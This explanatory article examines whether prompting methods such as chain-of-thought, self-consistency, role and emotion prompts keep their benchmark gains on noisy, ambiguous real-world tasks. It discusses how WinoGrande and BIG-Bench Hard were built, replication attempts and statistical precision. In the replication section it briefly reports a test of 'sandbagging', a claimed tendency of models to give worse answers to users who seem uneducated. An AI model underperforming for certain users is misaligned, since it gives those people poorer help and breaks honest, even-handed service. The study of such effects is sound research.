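# Do prompting gains on curated reasoning benchmarks carry over to noisy, ambiguous real-world tasks?

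## Prompting methods and what it means for a gain to carry over

A large language model is a program that takes an input, called the prompt, and continues the text piece by piece to produce an answer. The wording of the prompt affects the quality of the answer, and researchers have proposed many ways to take advantage of this. A prompting method is a way of wording or structuring the input, or of combining several outputs, to improve answers without retraining the model.

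Researchers usually justify such a method by a higher score on a curated benchmark, a test with questions selected and cleaned so that each has one agreed answer. Two well-known examples are WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 set of 23 reasoning tasks. People at work deal with messier material, such as an email with half the facts missing, a note full of abbreviations, or a request that two colleagues would read differently. Whether the higher score predicts how well the method works on such material is an empirical question, separate from whether models do worse on messy input.

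### The methods

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before a new question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made it popular in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints their translation prompt, which gives "sea otter => loutre de mer" and a few more such pairs, then "cheese =>" for the model to complete. A prompt with no examples is zero-shot. The examples are meant to reduce uncertainty about the task. Brown and colleagues point out that a request for a table of world records in the 200m dash leaves open what the table should include and how it should look, and that even a person might want to see a sample first. Few-shot prompting was therefore partly a remedy for vague requests, although Brown and colleagues measured its value on more than two dozen existing datasets.

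Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting makes the model write out reasoning steps before its answer. Prompts with examples that showed only questions and answers had done little for problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the reasoning steps to the examples. In the best-known one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only "The answer is 11." The CoT prompt first works out that the cans hold six balls and that "5 + 6 = 11". With eight such examples, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and on one-step problems it was very small or negative.

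Wei and colleagues also tested what produced the gain. The model scored about the same as it did without CoT when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or when it gave its reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K. The gain seems to depend on writing out steps in ordinary language before the answer.

Worked examples take effort to write and must suit the task. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", placed after the question. They then fed the reasoning back to the model in a second prompt to get the final answer. On GSM8K, accuracy of the GPT-3 version they used rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, but they found no gain on two commonsense benchmarks.

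A single chain of thought can go wrong at any step. By default these experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the likeliest next piece of text, so each question got exactly one chain. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, leaves the prompt alone: the same tennis-ball examples and the same question go in many times, with some randomness in the output. The final answer is the one on which most chains agree:

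answer = the value *a* that maximizes the number of chains *i* with *aᵢ = a*

Majority voting over several reasoning chains is based on the idea that correct chains tend to reach the same answer while faulty ones reach different answers. With 40 chains per question, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues note that the vote needs a fixed set of possible answers. Forty differently worded summaries, for example, have no majority unless there is a way to judge whether two of them agree.

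Least-to-most prompting addresses problems that are harder than the examples in the prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model split a problem into easier ones and solve them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and the examples in the prompt had two or three words. On lists of four words, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting scored 84.2% and least-to-most scored 94.0%. On lists of twelve, CoT scored 31.8% and least-to-most 74.0%. On SCAN, a benchmark for translating short commands into sequences of actions, CoT scored 16.2% and least-to-most 99.7%.

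Re-reading repeats the question without changing how the model is asked to reason. Most language models process text in one direction, so they read the early words of a question without information from the later ones. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the question, then "Read the question again:", then the question once more, so that the model could use the whole first copy when processing the second. Most gains were a few points, and some scores fell. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, ChatGPT's score without chain-of-thought prompting dropped from 63.78% to 59.45%. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the entire prompt and found a significant improvement in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, with no losses. When they also asked for step-by-step thinking, they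 found 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They had expected this because step-by-step answers often begin by restating the question.

Role prompts give the model an identity whose expertise it should draw on, as in "From now on, you are an excellent math teacher". In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), a role raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA and from 23.8% to 84.2% on joining the last letters of words. The paper attributes these gains to the role implicitly triggering CoT. If so, part of the apparent benefit of a persona comes from writing out steps, which would fit the finding in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) that personas did not improve accuracy on 2,410 factual questions.

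Emotion prompts add a sentence such as "This is very important to my career". Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, took the idea from psychology, where encouragement and social pressure can improve people's performance. They reported a 115% relative improvement on tasks from BIG-Bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard comes. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually change average accuracy only slightly.

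### Reasoning models

Most of these methods date from a time when models reasoned in writing mainly because the prompt led them to. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, even without an instruction to do so. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as large-scale reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, after which the model spends extra computation on planning and correcting itself. OpenAI's guide to such models, *Reasoning best practices*, says that "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder them. Advice on including examples in prompts has changed less, and OpenAI's 2026 guide *Prompt engineering* still recommends them for steering a model toward a new task.

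Reasoning models complicate any comparison of results with and without a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, because they reason even without one. The prompt may therefore add nothing even on the benchmark, in which case there is no gain to test on real-world tasks.

### Measuring the gain

For one model and one set of questions *Q*, the gain is

gain(*Q*) = score on *Q* with the method − score on *Q* without it

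The usual baseline for CoT is a direct answer, in which the prompt tells the model to answer at once. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) use this baseline in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, but they caution that CoT uses more computation than a direct answer and that a truly fair comparison would give both the same amount.

The size of a gain depends heavily on the baseline. Kojima and colleagues tested a model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, using two wordings of the request for a final answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. The score with that prompt hardly differed between the two wordings, so nearly all of the apparent 42-point gain came from a wording that sharply lowered the baseline.

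The 115% gain reported by Li and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that it averages two relative increases from low baselines. Scores rose 17% with human-written prompts (from 10.16 to 11.92) and 213% with program-generated prompts (from 2.39 to 7.47). On that scale 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, so the gains are under two points and about five. Both gains also count only the best-scoring of eleven emotional sentences for each task. Averaged over all eleven, the score with human-written prompts rose from 10.16 to 10.61. Gains are harder to misread when they are given in points against a stated baseline. For example, self-consistency's 17.9-point gain on GSM8K is over CoT, not over direct answers.

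A gain carries over when it is about as large on real or messy tasks as on the benchmark. Suppose that a model answers a set of clean questions and a set of messy ones, each with and without some method. Two invented outcomes for the messy questions show what matters:

| Questions | Without the method | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Messy, case A | 45 | 59 | 14 |
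| Messy, case B | 45 | 46 | 1 |

Accuracy falls in both cases, and by a lot. In case A the method is still worth using, since it adds 14 points where it used to add 15. In case B it has become almost useless. Somebody who tested only the model without the method would see a fall of 15 points either way and could not tell the cases apart. Somebody who tested only the model with the method would see falls of 16 and 29, but could not tell how much of either to blame on the method. The two falls are needed together, because

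gain on clean − gain on messy = fall with the method − fall without it

which gives 16 − 15 = 1 in case A and 29 − 15 = 14 in case B.

Case A is not far-fetched. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing image classifiers lost 11% to 14% in accuracy on the new pictures. Yet the differences between classifiers survived. Their scores lay close to a line,

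new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

so that a lead of ten points on the old test became a lead of about eleven on the new one. These were gains from better models and not from better prompts, and the new photographs were as carefully cleaned as the old. The result does show that a large fall in accuracy and full carry-over can occur together.

Many robustness studies report only how much accuracy falls when the input is altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) altered the text of competition math problems in 13 ways and found average accuracy drops of up to 54% among open-weight reasoning models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) added typos, stray characters and rewordings to popular benchmarks, and average performance dropped by as much as about 21%. Its multiple-choice prompt asked for the letter of the answer, so its main results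 come close to measuring performance without the prompting method, although it also examines whether strategies applied when the model answers reduce the drop. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gives 13 models a partial chain of thought, either correct or corrupted, and compares accuracy between the two, so every condition includes written reasoning. These drops are useful to know for anyone who relies on a model, but they don't show whether the prompting method still improves accuracy on altered inputs.

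### The inference and its premises

The inference at issue is that a gain on a curated benchmark implies a similar gain in real use. Sprague and colleagues describe an informal version as common among readers of the literature, who expect CoT to beat direct answers on nearly all reasoning problems. Khan and colleagues recently drew this kind of inference. They tested expert roles combined with CoT on 20 models and seven benchmarks, found improvements of up to 44 points, and recommended the combination as "a practical, resource-efficient solution" for diverse domains.

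The 44-point gain matches the result of one model, Gemma3-12b, on AQuA. The model scored 20.87% with a plain prompt, 23.23% with "Let's think step by step" and 67.32% with a role. The questions have five options, so the two lower scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing, while two other models of similar size scored 66.93% and 70.08% with the plain prompt. The role may mostly have fixed a fault in how the model gave its answers or in how the scoring program read them. On GSM8K, the much larger GPT-4.1 scored about a point lower with a role than without one.

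Even a sound benchmark gain supports a prediction about practice only with further premises:

1. The gain repeats. Other researchers, with new questions and newer models, get roughly the same improvement.
2. The gain covers the kind of reasoning that the work requires. A method that helps with arithmetic may do nothing for a judgment about tone or motive.
3. The gain survives noise, meaning text that is irrelevant, wrong or garbled, while the question still has one right answer.
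4. The gain survives unclear requests. Some are ambiguous, with more than one reading; others are underspecified, clear in meaning but short of the information that an answer needs. The best response may then be a question or a refusal to guess, for which a benchmark with one agreed answer usually has no credit to give.
5. The gain shows up on real documents, where long text, specialist language and missing facts come together.

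The fifth premise is nearly the same as the conclusion. Measuring performance on the documents in question, with and without the method, would settle whether the gain carries over to that task, even if the other four premises were false. Without that measurement, a user has to rely on premises 1 to 4, and the prediction no longer follows if any one of them is false.

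## How WinoGrande and BIG-Bench Hard were built and what they leave out

A prompting gain is an average over a benchmark's questions, so it depends on how those questions were chosen. Crowdworkers wrote about 77,000 questions for WinoGrande, which deliberately excluded ambiguous ones and kept 12,282 in its final version. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) are more varied, but they too are mostly short, self-contained and easy to mark.

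### WinoGrande

WinoGrande enlarges the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles that experts wrote by hand. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) traces the challenge back to a pair of sentences by Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence. Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, but readers who know something about councils and demonstrations take it to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Because the sentences differ in a single word, their structure doesn't help a model decide which group "they" means. Kocijan and colleagues explain that the format appealed to researchers because people resolve such pronouns without effort and the scoring is clear.

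By 2019, language models scored around 90% on versions of the Winograd Schema Challenge. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that accidental cues explained part of this. In one puzzle, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Roofs and repairs often occur together in text, so a model can choose "roof" without working out what happened. An earlier analysis had found that 37 of the 273 puzzles were of this sort.

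Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted more questions, and harder ones, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $0.40 per pair of twin sentences. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Workers also had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which made the topics much more diverse. Each sentence had a blank in place of the pronoun, and the options were two people or two objects.

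Three other workers then checked each question. A question stayed in the dataset only if a majority chose the right option, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words around the blank did not reveal the answer by association. About 53,000 questions, or 68%, passed.

Checks of this kind can catch a cue inside one question, but not a pattern that runs through thousands of them. For that, Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote a filtering algorithm called AFLite. Its principle is that if a very simple statistical model can predict the answer to a question, the question probably contains a cue. It works as follows:

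1. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on 6,000 of the questions and dropped those from the benchmark. They then used RoBERTa to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text.
2. AFLite trains 64 linear classifiers, models that predict the answer from a weighted sum of those numbers. Each one trains on a different random set of 10,000 questions and predicts the answers to all the others.
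3. Each question gets a score from the classifiers that did not train on it: score = correct predictions ÷ all predictions.
4. AFLite takes the questions that score at least 0.75 and deletes the 500 highest, or all of them if there are fewer than 500.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on what remains. It stops after a round that deletes fewer than 500 questions, or once no more than 10,000 are left.

The filter left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues divided them into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for testing.

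AFLite flagged a pair of sentences about a monkey that loved playing with balls and ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". The pleasant word goes with the thing the monkey likes. A filter that counts words hardly helps here, because no single word reveals the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide, to measure how far the questions with one answer lay from the questions with the other. It was 2.53 for the full set, 2.42 after a word-based filter and 0.12 after AFLite.

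The AFLite filter often deleted one twin and kept the other. About a third of the final questions have no twin and so lack the control that Winograd's format provided. People still found the questions easy. The majority vote of three workers was right on 94.0% of the test set, while the best model of the time reached 79.1%.

Every Winograd sentence is grammatically ambiguous, and the task is to resolve that ambiguity. The checkers removed sentences that stay ambiguous even to a reader with common sense, because WinoGrande allows one correct option per question and a model that picked the other defensible reading would be marked wrong. The removed sentences are the ones that resemble unclear requests at work, such as "send her the file" in a team with two women. A gain on WinoGrande, however large, is therefore no evidence that the gain carries over to such requests.

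AFLite changes the mix of questions in another way. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) criticizes adversarial filtering, which builds a test from examples that some model fails. This can remove whole skills from the test because the model already has them, even if the task needs them. A benchmark without easy questions may also overstate the average benefit of a prompting method, because people at work ask easy questions too, and the method has little to add on those.

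### BIG-Bench Hard

BBH has the same bias toward difficulty, since it consists of 23 tasks that models did poorly on in 2022. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes BBH's tasks and faults and introduces a replacement. In one task the model gives the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". In others it answers questions about a small table of penguins, closes a sequence of brackets or names the shape that a series of drawing commands produces. Together the tasks require at least eleven broad skills, including arithmetic, deduction and a sense of humor.

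Kazemi and colleagues credit BBH's success partly to this variety and partly to its difficulty at the time. They also point out that a few simple rules can check every answer. This made the benchmark easy to use, but it also excluded any task whose answers need judgment to grade.

They list several weaknesses, and each affects how to read a prompting gain:

- Guessing earns a good deal. Eight tasks have two possible answers and another five have at most five. If every task counts equally, random choice scores at least 22% on average.
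- Some questions have shortcuts. In the task on geometric shapes, whenever the drawing commands include exactly three of the type "L" (draw a line), the answer is "triangle". A prompt that led a model to list the commands one by one could raise its score without any improvement in spatial reasoning.
- Inputs are short. They average 700 characters across tasks, or roughly 120 words, whereas real reasoning problems, as Kazemi and colleagues remark, typically involve large amounts of text.
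- Most problems take only a few steps of reasoning, because a few steps were enough to defeat the models of 2022.

By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers were dropping it from their reports. Scores that high leave little room to measure the effect of a prompting method, since a model that gets 92% with a direct answer can gain at most 8 points. A method could add almost nothing to such a score and still help on harder work. A large gain in 2022 also doesn't show that a method is useful on ordinary work today.

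BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a longer and harder one. Kazemi and colleagues tried each new task on two Gemini models and revised it until both scored below 70%. When they lengthened the true-or-false expressions, for example, one model still scored well by writing a line of Python to evaluate them, so they replaced some of the symbols with verbal statements.

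BBEH uses messier material, but in a controlled way. It replaces the penguin table with large tables in which a faulty program has overwritten some cells with "ERROR". The prompt describes the fault and lists the missing values in order, so a careful reader can restore the table and compute the one right answer. Damaged spreadsheets in an office rarely come with such a list. BBEH can show whether a method helps with long inputs and distractors, but responses are still marked automatically against a single correct answer.

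### Reworded and repeated questions

Some questions that passed WinoGrande's checks are still flawed. The answers to the test set are private, so researchers often report scores on the 1,267 validation questions. *WINOWHAT* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) removed 82 of these, or 6.5%, for faults such as bad grammar or answers that can be guessed by word association. One annotator had doubts about 22 more. Flaws at that rate matter when two methods differ by two or three points, but matter little when the gap is 20.

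Gevers and colleagues then reworded the remaining questions so that the blank came at the end. Five language models proposed versions, and the researchers picked the best or, in 433 cases, made changes by hand. Every model they tested scored lower on the new wording. A score of 0.50 is what guessing would earn:

| Model | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.78 | 0.70 |
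| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| OPT 66B | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Memorization of exact sentences explains little of the fall. Gevers and colleagues looked for the original validation questions in the public training data of two model families. They found none in Pythia's data and 22 in that of the first Llama models, which did not do significantly better on those 22.

A second explanation, the change in scoring, is harder to rule out. For the original wording, the researchers put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words that followed. With the blank at the end, they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. Because the wording and the scoring changed together, Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. The new sentences are also sometimes stilted, because moving the blank to the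 end often requires a construction such as "the one that was closer was the...". The experiment gives reason to doubt that a WinoGrande score measures common sense independently of phrasing, but it is weaker evidence of how much natural rephrasing would lower the score.

WinoWhat doesn't test prompting methods. It scores models by probability rather than by a written answer, so none of them was instructed to reason. It therefore measures only how much performance falls without a prompting method, but determining whether a gain carries over also requires measuring the fall with one. The models are also old by now. The most recent of the four in the table is Gemma 2, from 2024.

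Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark for current models, on November 24, 2026. In it, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the best it can do, and hide its floor, what it does dependably. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

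The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had several tries and any success counted, they passed every family. Kelly and colleagues then gave credit for a family only if the model was right on all four tries at all four variants. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of this drop occurs because a family requires sixteen correct answers. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. This limits methods that combine several outputs, such as the majority vote in self-consistency. Voting corrects occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right, but it cannot fix questions the model usually gets wrong, and may make those wrong answers more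 consistent.

Two features of the exam limit its bearing on written work. Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from a seed question, which they admitted only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general. Most of the difficulty is also visual. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 questions with an image and 228 with text alone, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

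They also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering, which is the closest the exam comes to testing a prompting method. Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text and symbols, so the gain on text questions would be a poor guide to the gain on a scanned form or a photograph of a whiteboard.

### Five conditions that the tests omit

It helps to write the gain as a sum over types of input:

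gain = Σ *p(x)* · *g(x)*

Here *p(x)* is the share of inputs that are of type *x*, and *g(x)* is the gain on inputs of that type. Suppose a method adds 20 points on multi-step questions and nothing on single-step ones. It adds 14 points on a benchmark where 70% of the questions are multi-step, but only 4 points in an office where 20% are. The gain is smaller only because the mix of questions is different, since the method works as well as before on each type and no input is noisy or unclear.

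Real work can differ from a curated benchmark in more ways than its mix of questions. One WinoGrande question that survived AFLite begins "Robert woke up at 9:00am while Samuel woke up at 6:00am". The reader then has to decide which of the two had less time to get ready for school, and the answer is Robert. The altered versions in this table are invented:

| Condition | Altered version | Right answer |
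|---|---|---|
| The inputs change | "robert up at 9, samuel 6am (sister was up b4 5!!) so _ had less time b4 school" | Robert |
| The right answer changes for a given input | The original sentence, at a school where Robert's class starts at 1 p.m. and Samuel's at 7 a.m. | Samuel |
| There is no single right answer | "Robert and Samuel both woke up at 6:00am, so _ had less time" | Neither, without more information |
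| The document is long | A 60-page school file with Robert's waking time on page 4 and Samuel's on page 51 | Robert |
| The output is open-ended | "Write to Robert's parents about his mornings" | Many acceptable letters |

The misspelled version is the simplest case because the facts and the answer stay the same, so a benchmark maker could add such questions and keep the old answer key. Experiments can test whether *g(x)* is as large for these questions as for clean text, and researchers have run such experiments with distractors and typos.

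The school with two starting times is a different problem, because the model receives the same words as before but the local timetable makes the usual answer wrong. Offices have many such conventions. "Urgent" may mean within the hour in one department and by Friday in another. Winograd's twin sentences don't test this, because the text changes along with the answer ("less" becomes "more"). A benchmark that gives each text one fixed answer cannot represent a convention that the text leaves out. There is also little reason to expect a reasoning prompt to help, since a model that reasons carefully from the ordinary assumption that school starts at the same time for everybody will give the usual answer, Robert, more reliably. The remedy is to put the timetable in the prompt.

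The sentence is underspecified if both boys wake at six, whereas "Robert told Samuel that he had overslept" is ambiguous. WinoGrande's two options give a model no way to point out either problem. Its scores therefore wouldn't rise if a prompting method made a model better at noticing such problems, or fall if the method made it choose more confidently. Later experiments with unclear requests needed different scoring to measure these effects.

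A longer document could increase or reduce the gain from prompting. Written reasoning might help a model collect the two times from distant pages and compare them, but it might also carry a mistake from page 4 through everything that follows. WinoGrande questions average 21 words, so they provide no evidence about the effect of length, and BBH provides very little.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. The letter to Robert's parents can be accurate but tactless, or kind but vague, and readers will weigh these faults differently. A gain is still possible in principle, but somebody has to decide what makes a letter better before *g(x)* has a value. Different grading rules may well give different gains for the same pair of letters.

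### The case for curation

These omissions are deliberate, and most are defensible. Bowman and Dahl count reliable labels among the basic requirements of a benchmark. They distinguish between careless mislabeling, unclear instructions to annotators, and legitimate disagreement. Their example of legitimate disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American speakers would say no, but some officials have argued that it does. Marking either answer as the only correct one would record a custom rather than a fact about reasoning.

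Such cases are common in datasets that have been cleaned less. Bowman and Dahl cite an analysis of several datasets on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It found that 20% of examples were significantly ambiguous. In Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 36% of annotators' short answers differed significantly from the majority answer.

When annotators disagree this much, a model trained on many such examples can learn which answer they usually give and outscore any individual annotator, who reports only a personal judgment. The higher score looks like superhuman understanding, but it partly reflects skill at predicting the most common answer.

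The effect on a prompting gain is easier to calculate. Suppose that a share *a* of the questions have two options and a key no better than a coin toss. On those questions every method scores 50% on average, so

measured gain = (1 − *a*) × gain on the clear questions

With *a* at 20%, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8. Random labels therefore shrink a gain but don't reverse it. The distortion is worse when the labels systematically favor one reading, because a method can then score better by choosing that reading more often.

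Cleaning also makes large tests affordable, because a computer can mark thousands of questions at almost no cost if each has one agreed answer. Large tests are needed because small gains are hard to tell from chance. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand questions under typical conditions. WinoGrande's validation set has only 1,267, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. If people have to grade letters or summaries by hand, marking thousands of them is expensive, and a modest gain may go undetected in a smaller test.

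Bowman and Dahl find collecting questions from real use attractive but often unworkable, so in many cases researchers still have to select examples. The questions people ask an existing product reflect what they believe it can do, so they leave out whatever users have given up asking. Pronoun puzzles could be drawn from any ordinary text, but the answers would depend so heavily on factual knowledge that the test would reveal little about language understanding.

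Bowman and Dahl's own standard of validity shows the limit of the defense. They write that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should bring similar improvements on any other reasonable data "for the same task and language domain". WinoGrande's task is to fill a blank in a sentence or two that crowdworkers wrote for the purpose, so even a flawless version would support predictions only about other short puzzles of that kind. Predictions about contracts or patient notes would need other evidence. In 2021 Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all of their criteria.

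## Whether the gains repeat on new questions and newer models

A benchmark gain can predict something about real work only if other researchers can reproduce it on new questions or newer models. Researchers who tried to reproduce the best-known gains have mostly found much smaller ones, and often none distinguishable from chance. Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Recent models often write out their reasoning without being told to, so "think step by step" adds little. Many models still do better when they write out their reasoning than when they answer immediately.

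### A replication with six models

Many published results in psychology have failed to replicate, partly because of small samples and selective reporting. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, suspected that research on prompting had the same weaknesses. In June 2024 they tried to replicate five published effects on six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Four came from prompting methods: "Let's think step by step", expert roles, emotional sentences and re-reading. The fifth was "sandbagging", a reported tendency of models to give worse answers to users who seem uneducated, which they tested by putting a short biography of the user before each question.

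They took their questions from five benchmarks of common sense, arithmetic, science and trick puzzles, but did not trust the benchmarks as they stood. In CommonsenseQA, for instance, 10.9% of the questions had punctuation errors that a simple program could find. So they picked 150 error-free questions from each benchmark by hand, 750 in all. They also double-checked the models' answers by hand.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, "Let's think step by step" changed accuracy by 0%. Expert roles and emotional sentences each raised it by about 1%, and the biographies lowered it by about 1%. None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences as large more than 5% of the time. In Kojima and colleagues' original experiments, the same sentence produced an average improvement of 35.93%, according to Vaugrante and colleagues.

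Re-reading did better and significantly improved both Llama 3 models. But it did not significantly improve GPT-3.5, for which Xu and colleagues originally reported gains.

Vaugrante and colleagues also recalculated the 115% improvement claimed for emotional sentences on BIG-Bench tasks. They got 4.42% when they averaged over all the sentences, which matches the results for human-written prompts alone. In Li and colleagues' results, the averaged score still rises from 2.39 to 5.20 (118%) with the program-generated prompts. Combining the two sets of prompts in the way that produced the 115% gives an improvement of about 61%.

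So choosing the best sentence for each task accounts for roughly half of the gain originally claimed, and most of the rest comes from how poorly the program's prompts scored to begin with. Even with an emotional sentence added, those prompts scored about half as well as the human-written prompts did without one.

The result for chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting needs a different caution, because GPT-4o was probably reasoning in writing both with and without the CoT sentence. Vaugrante and colleagues told the models to put the final answer after a marker, but deliberately let them write anything before it. Without the CoT sentence, GPT-4o's responses averaged 531 characters, far more than a bare answer needs. With it, they averaged 931 characters, and accuracy hardly changed.

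This comparison is useful for deciding whether to add the sentence to a prompt, but it can't show whether written reasoning helps. That would require a baseline in which the model answers immediately. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that newer models reason by default, but they add that GPT-3.5 often did not, and that the sentence brought it no significant gain either.

### How precisely a test can measure a gain

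A non-significant result doesn't show that a method has no effect. The test may have had too few questions to detect a modest one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for working out how precise a test is. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one random set of questions to another, is

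standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 150 questions has a standard error of 3.3 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so the margin of error is plus or minus 6.4 points.

A gain is the difference between two scores and inherits the uncertainty of both. If the two are independent, the standard error of the gain is √(3.3² + 3.3²). Testing whether a gain carries over takes four scores, two on clean questions and two on messy ones, and the errors add up in the same way:

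| Quantity, at 80% accuracy and 150 questions per score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 3.3 points | ±6.4 points |
| A gain | 4.6 points | ±9.1 points |
| A difference between two gains | 6.5 points | ±12.8 points |

With a test of this size, a method could therefore add 12 points on the clean questions and nothing on the messy ones without the difference being statistically significant.

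These margins are wider than they need to be when both conditions use the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard with or without the method, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. Only the questions whose result changes matter. If the method turns *b* wrong answers into right ones and *c* right answers into wrong ones, then

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

and, for small gains, the standard error is about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*.

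If the two sets of results were unrelated, about 48 of the 150 answers would change between conditions, and the margin would again be 9.1 points. With a correlation of 0.5, about 24 answers change and the margin narrows to 6.4 points. If only ten answers change, the margin is about 4 points. Pairing also narrows the margin for a difference between two gains, from 12.8 to about 9 points at a correlation of 0.5. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it needs no further questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general practice.

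Vaugrante and colleagues seem not to have used a paired test. The test statistics they report for Llama 3 70B fit a test that treats the two conditions as if they had used separate questions. The largest gain they found from CoT was 8.67 points, or 13 more correct answers out of 150, for that model on CommonsenseQA. They counted it as non-significant. A paired test would make the gain significant if the prompt fixed 20 answers and spoiled 7, but not if it fixed 40 and spoiled 27, and the reported gain is consistent with either case.

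The same model lost 11.33 points on StrategyQA, a statistically significant drop. But testing six models on five benchmarks makes 30 comparisons for each method, so one or two should pass the 5% threshold by chance.

The averages over all the benchmarks are more reliable. With 750 questions and 80% accuracy, the margin of error for a single model's gain is about 4 points, even without pairing. Averaging over six models narrows it further, but less than using six times as many questions would, because all the models answered the same ones. A particular model could still have gained a few points, but the results are hard to reconcile with a gain near the original average of 36%, at least for these models and this baseline.

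### Gains from invalid reasoning

Gains on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) have held up better, but the reasoning in the prompts' worked examples contributes less to them than one would expect. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on all 23 BBH tasks. They compared prompts that asked only for the answer with CoT prompts that contained three worked examples, then rewrote the examples so that the reasoning was wrong but the final answer was still right.

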